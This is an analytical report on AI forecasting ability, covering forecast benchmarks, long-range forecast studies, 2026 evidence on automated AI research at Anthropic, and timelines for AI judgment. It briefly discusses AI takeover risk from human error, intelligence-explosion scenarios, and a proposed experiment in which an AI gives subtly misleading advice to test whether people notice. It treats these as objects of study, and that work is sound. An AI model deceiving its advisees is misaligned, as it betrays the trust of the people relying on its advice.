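Researchers can use randomised experiments to score causal forecasts about the real world. Because they assign the treatments by chance, a hidden factor like the crisis in the example can't influence who gets which treatment. In *Predicting experimental results*, researchers showed academics how hard people worked at a task under three rates of pay, then asked them to forecast the effort under 15 other conditions, such as comparing participants with their peers. Of the 314 academics invited, 208 gave complete forecasts. Researchers could put the same questions to an AI before running an experiment.

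Tests of language models have often used research papers. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo et al., 2024), models and neuroscientists saw two versions of a paper's abstract, one with altered findings. The models picked the real version more often than the scientists did. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) tested predictions of which of two research ideas would score better on a benchmark. A specially trained system beat human experts, but leading general-purpose models did no better than guessing.

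The general-purpose models did poorly in the second study, which suggests that this skill needed its own training. Both tests also leave out much of scientific judgment, because someone else has already decided which problem is worth studying and which ideas to compare. The forecaster only has to choose between two answers.

### Forecasts 25 years ahead

A policy's effects can last for decades, but most questions in AI forecasting tests resolve within months. A proper experiment on forecasts of ten years or more takes at least ten years. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that most arguments about such forecasts rely on anecdotes.

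*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) used forecasts collected in 1988 and 1997. Participants estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also forecast changes to national borders. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gives long-range forecasters a fair chance.

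Knowing the subject helped with long-range forecasts about nuclear proliferation but not about borders. Specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034 on the nuclear questions, against 0.057 for the other participants (an effect of 0.40 standard deviations). Border specialists scored 0.097 on the border questions, against 0.092 for the other participants. As forecasts looked further ahead, errors also grew about 2.5 times as fast on the border questions as on the nuclear ones.

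The nuclear result depends on very few people and events. Only 4 of the 13 participants in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were proliferation specialists, and only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed their nuclear status. When Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had also acquired the bomb, the specialists' lead grew. When they assumed instead that there had been a nuclear war, the lead disappeared. The study also compared specialists with other forecasters, so it doesn't show how well superforecasters would do over 25 years.

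No AI system has a record that long. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the ideal test would remove all knowledge of modern events from a model and ask it to forecast them. Telling a model to forget those events doesn't remove the knowledge, so researchers would probably have to train a model only on old text.

One possible problem appears in *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a companion analysis that Lee and colleagues cite. It looked at models' forecasts of how much money civilizations in the game would have 180 to 210 turns ahead. For each forecast, the models gave a low figure and put only a 10% chance on the result falling below that figure. About half of the results did. A policymaker who relied on such forecasts would be badly prepared for a collapse.

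Long-range forecasts can be hard to doubt because forecasters may agree for years before anyone learns the outcome. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten asked for the chance that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's AI gave 7%, Preseen's gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on the wording. They could agree because all three are right or because they share the same assumptions.

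### Analysis and intuition

Many of these weaknesses might matter less if research can replace intuition. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, argues that in forecasting it often can. He accepts that language models lack the unspoken sense of how things usually go that people get from living, but thinks an AI can make up for much of this by looking up similar cases and analysing almost every part of a question explicitly. He also thinks some of its current problems, such as failing to read certain web pages, will be fairly easy to fix.

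This argument is convincing for questions with a good historical record. The Freeciv manual is further evidence for it, because a model that reacted badly to changes in the game did much better with written knowledge. The argument is weaker when the record is short or when the answer depends on what a particular leader intends. More research can also produce a thorough answer to an unhelpful question.

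De Neufville thinks the hardest problem may be deciding how to use forecasts. A decision-maker can rarely do much with the probability of one outcome. She needs to know why the outcome is likely and what would make it less likely, and she has to compare many alternatives. Human teams are often too slow and expensive for this, so he expects AI to make forecasting more useful.

Before anyone can make a forecast, someone has to decide which alternatives and outcomes to ask about. In a tournament, the organisers do this, and forecasters don't lose points for failing to suggest a better policy. Good Judgment's *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions* argues that leading models still write unclear forecasting questions. The company has a commercial reason to stress this, but the skill is important. For example, a question about halving colds could refer to the number of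 colds or the number of people who catch one.

AI can do at least some of this work. In its answer about colds, FutureSearch's system warned that the US has no routine count of colds across the population, so it might be impossible to tell whether the rate had halved. It also suggested asking which of the proposed methods, such as vaccines or air cleaning, would have the most effect. These comments were useful, but they wouldn't affect the system's Brier score.

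Forecasting tournaments don't score how people choose between values. Suppose everyone agrees that a pause on AI training would reduce the risk of heavy damage by 1.1 percentage points and delay a useful medical tool by a year. One official might support the pause because she prioritizes preventing disasters, while another might oppose it because of the patients who would have to wait. With a better forecast, they could learn how many patients would be affected, but they would still have to decide how much weight to give them.

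Alexander suggests that forecasting could give AI systems a way to hold views on controversial subjects, because a benchmark could show which method of forming beliefs works best. That could help with the factual part of a dispute. But accurate forecasts would not show that a system had good values, since two systems with identical forecasts could recommend opposite policies.

A low probability also isn't enough to decide what to do. Alexander asked the same two AI forecasters about a treaty between the US and China to slow AI development, which people in his movement were working towards. One gave it a 1% chance and the other 2.2%. He remained hopeful because he thought AI forecasters hadn't proved themselves on this kind of question. Even if both forecasts were right, the work could be worthwhile if it made a treaty more likely and the treaty would do enough good.

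## Whether judgment is arriving in time

AI could become able to give excellent advice about AI too late for anyone to use that advice. "In time" can mean before AI systems do most AI research. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), if AI automates AI research, each improvement could help produce the next, and progress might speed up sharply even as improvements become harder to find. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI that can replace human researchers will compress decades of technological development into years or months.

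"In time" can also mean before people make the main decisions about AI. Some of those decisions, such as whether to slow down before automation, can't be made afterwards. They were still open in December 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for an industry-wide slowdown. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three rival developers supported him, while the head of Nvidia and President Trump disagreed. thezvi noted in early December that people had only recently begun to discuss what they would do with a superintelligence that followed their wishes.

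### How close automated research is

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. A straight line from 1% in February through 26% in August reaches 90% in about December 2027, and an S-shaped (logistic) curve through the same points reaches it in February 2027. Even at 90%, people might still be doing the most important tenth of the work.

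METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express reports that METR found Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured by an index that combines benchmark scores. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and found that human researchers were still in control. Staff with access to the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, which is much more than the increase in the overall rate of progress. Staff may be overestimating the help they get, or other parts of the work, such as waiting for experiments to run, may be limiting overall progress.

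Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defended the redactions, saying the details could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. He also pointed to METR's conclusion that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training models.

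In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from those models was low.

Five days later, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

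Lifland and colleagues use several methods, which put the arrival of the superhuman researcher anywhere from February 2027 to mid-2028. The methods are less independent than they look, because several rely on METR's estimates or on Anthropic's own figures. The group's views are also changing quickly. It infers from METR's report that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even under its most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. The group wants developers to pause or slow down, so it has an interest in conveying urgency, although it published the failed forecast itself.

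Other estimates are later. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. OpenAI's target for an AI researcher that can make progress on deep learning and alignment is March 2028, according to The Indian Express. That target is weaker evidence than a forecast and may refer to a less capable system than the one Lifland and colleagues define.

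Naam thinks such forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in research, citing the gap between benchmarks and messier real work at OpenAI and Google. Anthropic has not published comparable data, so he and METR could both be right about the companies they studied. If he is right in general, people have more time, but the messiness that delays automated research would probably delay good judgment too.

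### An unknown delay

The table below shows when wider judgment might arrive if it follows 6, 18 or 36 months after AI matched the best human forecasters. It uses July 2026 as the starting date, when the Forecasting Research Institute announced probable parity with superforecasters. It compares each arrival date with OpenAI's target and with December 2027, the latest date that would fit the AI Futures forecast. The arrival dates are this report's illustration, not a forecast by any of these groups.

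| Delay after July 2026 | Wider judgment arrives | Compared with December 2027 | Compared with March 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | January 2027 | 11 months before | 14 months before |
| 18 months | January 2028 | 1 month after | 2 months before |
| 36 months | July 2029 | 19 months after | 16 months after |

Judgment arrives by OpenAI's date if the delay is under 20 months, and by the AI Futures date if it is under 17 months. Nobody has measured this delay. Forecasting lags coding and mathematics by about 9 to 12 months on the contest results, but that is a different lag and can't be used to estimate this one.

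Institutions also need time to test a new adviser and learn when to trust it. If that takes a year, an AI that gains good judgment in January 2028 would start to influence decisions in January 2029. The longest acceptable delay would then fall to 8 months for OpenAI's target and 5 months for December 2027.

Faster AI progress would not necessarily help. Suppose judgment needs another 18 months of progress at the old rate. At twice that rate it would take nine months, but the remaining work on automating research would also take half as long, so the two would arrive in the same order. Judgment could even fall further behind if improving it depends on waiting for events, because a question about next year takes a year to resolve however fast the models are improving.

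### What a short lag can show

Forecasting reached expert level soon after coding and mathematics, even though it provides poor feedback for training. Some of the leading systems used general-purpose commercial models. Judgment may therefore improve with general capability, without dedicated training, in which case the remaining delay should be short. It is also possible that only the measurable part of judgment improves this way.

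The short lag hardly helps to choose between these explanations because both predict it. Suppose someone considers them equally likely. She thinks a lag this short had a 90% chance of occurring if all judgment comes free and an 80% chance if only the measurable part does. After seeing the short lag, she should put the probability that all judgment comes free at

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%

These numbers are invented, but any pair of similar probabilities gives a similar result. The lag is better evidence against a third view, that a skill as messy as forecasting would need its own breakthrough.

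The weaker results on conditional questions and on estimating the effects of changes favour the explanation that only the measurable part of judgment came quickly. Reports of fast progress in AI research also cover only some kinds of task. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on "well-specified tasks". Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) mentions preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, the ability to pick promising lines of research, on tasks with verifiable answers.

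Researchers can make more of judgment measurable. Once they build a good test of conditional forecasting, developers can use it to improve their models, as they did with ordinary forecasting. But some tests can't finish before OpenAI's target date. A test with one-year questions that starts in January 2027 will give results in January 2028, two months before that date, but one with five-year questions won't give them until 2032. So an AI might have good long-range judgment by 2028 before anyone could confirm it from its forecasting record.

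Automated research might also have to wait for judgment. Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the August update, thinks "epistemics and alignment" could become the bottleneck in automating coding, where epistemics means roughly the ability to form accurate beliefs. If technical skill is of limited use without epistemics, progress would slow until epistemics caught up, and the deadline would move later. This is a reason to think automated research and judgment might arrive together, but it applies only to the judgment that research requires. A company has more reason to train a model to pick good experiments than to tell a legislature which law would work.

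### Speeding up judgment on purpose

If the order of arrival matters, people can try to change it. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued for "differential intellectual progress", which means prioritizing intellectual progress that reduces risk over progress that increases it. For AI, they wanted safety work to outpace capabilities work.

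Better AI judgment could help people make decisions about AI, but it could also speed up AI research. The AI Futures Project treats research taste as one of the things that determine how fast AI improves itself, so an AI that is better at choosing experiments could bring automated research closer. Better advice on a treaty would do little to speed up experiments. Improving judgment before research is automated can therefore still work if people can improve judgment about policy separately from research taste.

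In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden wants AI to become better at "understanding", which includes forecasting, policy and philosophy, relative to "building", which includes coding and AI research. He thinks one can advance faster than the other because they usually call for different methods. Building has better feedback and more precise mathematical models, and its problems are easier to divide into parts. Understanding requires combining messy information from many fields and correcting for political bias.

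Finnveden believes most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors" by powerful people who don't want a takeover but underestimate the danger. His estimate of the risk would fall by more than half if he expected people to have well-calibrated beliefs about it. He credits many of his ideas to Carl Shulman's *80,000 Hours* podcast interview about government and society after human-level AI.

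Finnveden also describes a problem with his own proposal, which is that a team could spend a year on a forecasting system only for the next general model to do better without it. In AI, methods that exploit more computing power have tended to overtake methods built on human knowledge, a pattern known as the bitter lesson. The 2026 results partly support this concern, since Metaculus estimated that good scaffolds helped only about as much as nine months of model progress. Finnveden therefore favours work that benefits from more computing power, such as having AI write and resolve many forecasting questions.

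He expects there to be no outcomes to train on for forecasts more than a year ahead. He suggests using forecasts of 1 to 12 months to find out which kinds of argument lead people to the truth. People would have to be able to understand the lessons, such as whether arguments from analogy tend to work. Another team would have an AI give subtly misleading advice to see whether people noticed. This proposal is the most developed answer to the problem of unverifiable judgment, but it assumes that the kinds of argument that work over six months also work over ten years.

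Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt are less worried about work becoming obsolete in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). They argue that a temporary improvement is worthwhile if it comes during a critical period, and that even a small speed-up could put a protective capability ahead of a dangerous one. In the illustration above, wider judgment with an 18-month delay arrives one month after December 2027, so speeding it up by two months would be enough. They suggest collecting specialised data, building scaffolds, persuading companies to give these tools computing power, and preparing institutions to use them. Most of this can be done without the general agreement that delaying a dangerous technology often requires.

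Markets might do the same work anyway. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that outsiders may speed up the most profitable applications by only weeks or months, but think outsiders could speed up neglected ones by many months or even years. Forecasting has both kinds of application. Preseen's co-founder told AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that hedge funds are usually the quickest buyers. Forecasts of share prices therefore need little charitable help, but nobody has an equally obvious way to profit from better advice on AI policy.

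These tools could also cause harm. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that some coordination tools could help a small clique gain and keep power. A tool for making binding commitments could let people extort others with credible threats. They also discuss whether building useful applications would speed up AI in general. That risk is hard to dismiss for forecasting, because a company could use the same system to decide which safety measures to adopt and which research to fund. The best reply is that companies will use forecasting to choose research whether or not anyone helps them use it for safety.

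Another objection is that better advice may change few decisions. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten observes that governments already adopt policies that no honest expert supports, and he doubts that one more expert would change this just because it is an AI. People who build or invest in AI still post claims online that a quick check with it would correct. Alexander admits that he was no better when he discounted AI forecasts that gave a US-China treaty a low probability.

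AI forecasting may spread more easily than human forecasting has, partly because it is cheaper. FutureSearch's system produced Alexander's forecast about the common cold in five minutes for $8, while he thinks a team of human superforecasters would have taken weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. People who distrust a precise probability from a human may accept one from a machine, because they already imagine machines working that way. Finnveden says forecasting has spread slowly among people partly because it never let outsiders easily outcompete experienced professionals, who were slow to change their habits. Developers already score AI numerically, and he expects AI's other advantages to give institutions strong reasons to use it.

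These are good reasons to expect AI forecasts to spread eventually. But in Alexander's hopeful account, trust grows over many years as AI makes good calls in the late 2020s and early 2030s. Much of that would come after both dates in the illustration. Advice could influence a few officials or company leaders much sooner. Finnveden wants AI companies and governments to see its potential early so they start investing and preparing. But he expects working with governments to be slow, and tentatively favours improving the tools elsewhere before offering them to officials.

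### Use so far

There is little evidence that AI forecasting has affected public decisions. The Straits Times reports that the forecasting company Mantic has worked for the British government, without specifying on what, and gives a large American company likely scenarios for regulation in its industry. One of Mantic's founders says that customers already use its forecasts when trading. A co-founder of FutureSearch describes possible uses in choosing which medical treatments to fund. The people giving these accounts sell the product, and none names a decision that a forecast changed.

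Inside AI companies, by contrast, AI already has a measurable effect on research. In 2024 Finnveden thought leading developers might either work continuously to make their AI good at forecasting and strategy or use it almost entirely for other tasks, such as technical research. The published evidence from Anthropic is mostly about technical research. Finnveden also wanted forecasting projects inside the companies in case outsiders fell behind. Between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released when METR published its report. A start-up that advised a government that autumn would have been using older models than Anthropic's researchers were.

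Access to information may matter as much as access to models. Lifland and colleagues say METR's report was the biggest reason they changed their forecasts, and METR could write it only because Anthropic opened its records. An AI forecaster using public sources in October would have lacked that evidence however good its judgment, and because of the redactions it would still lack most of it in December.
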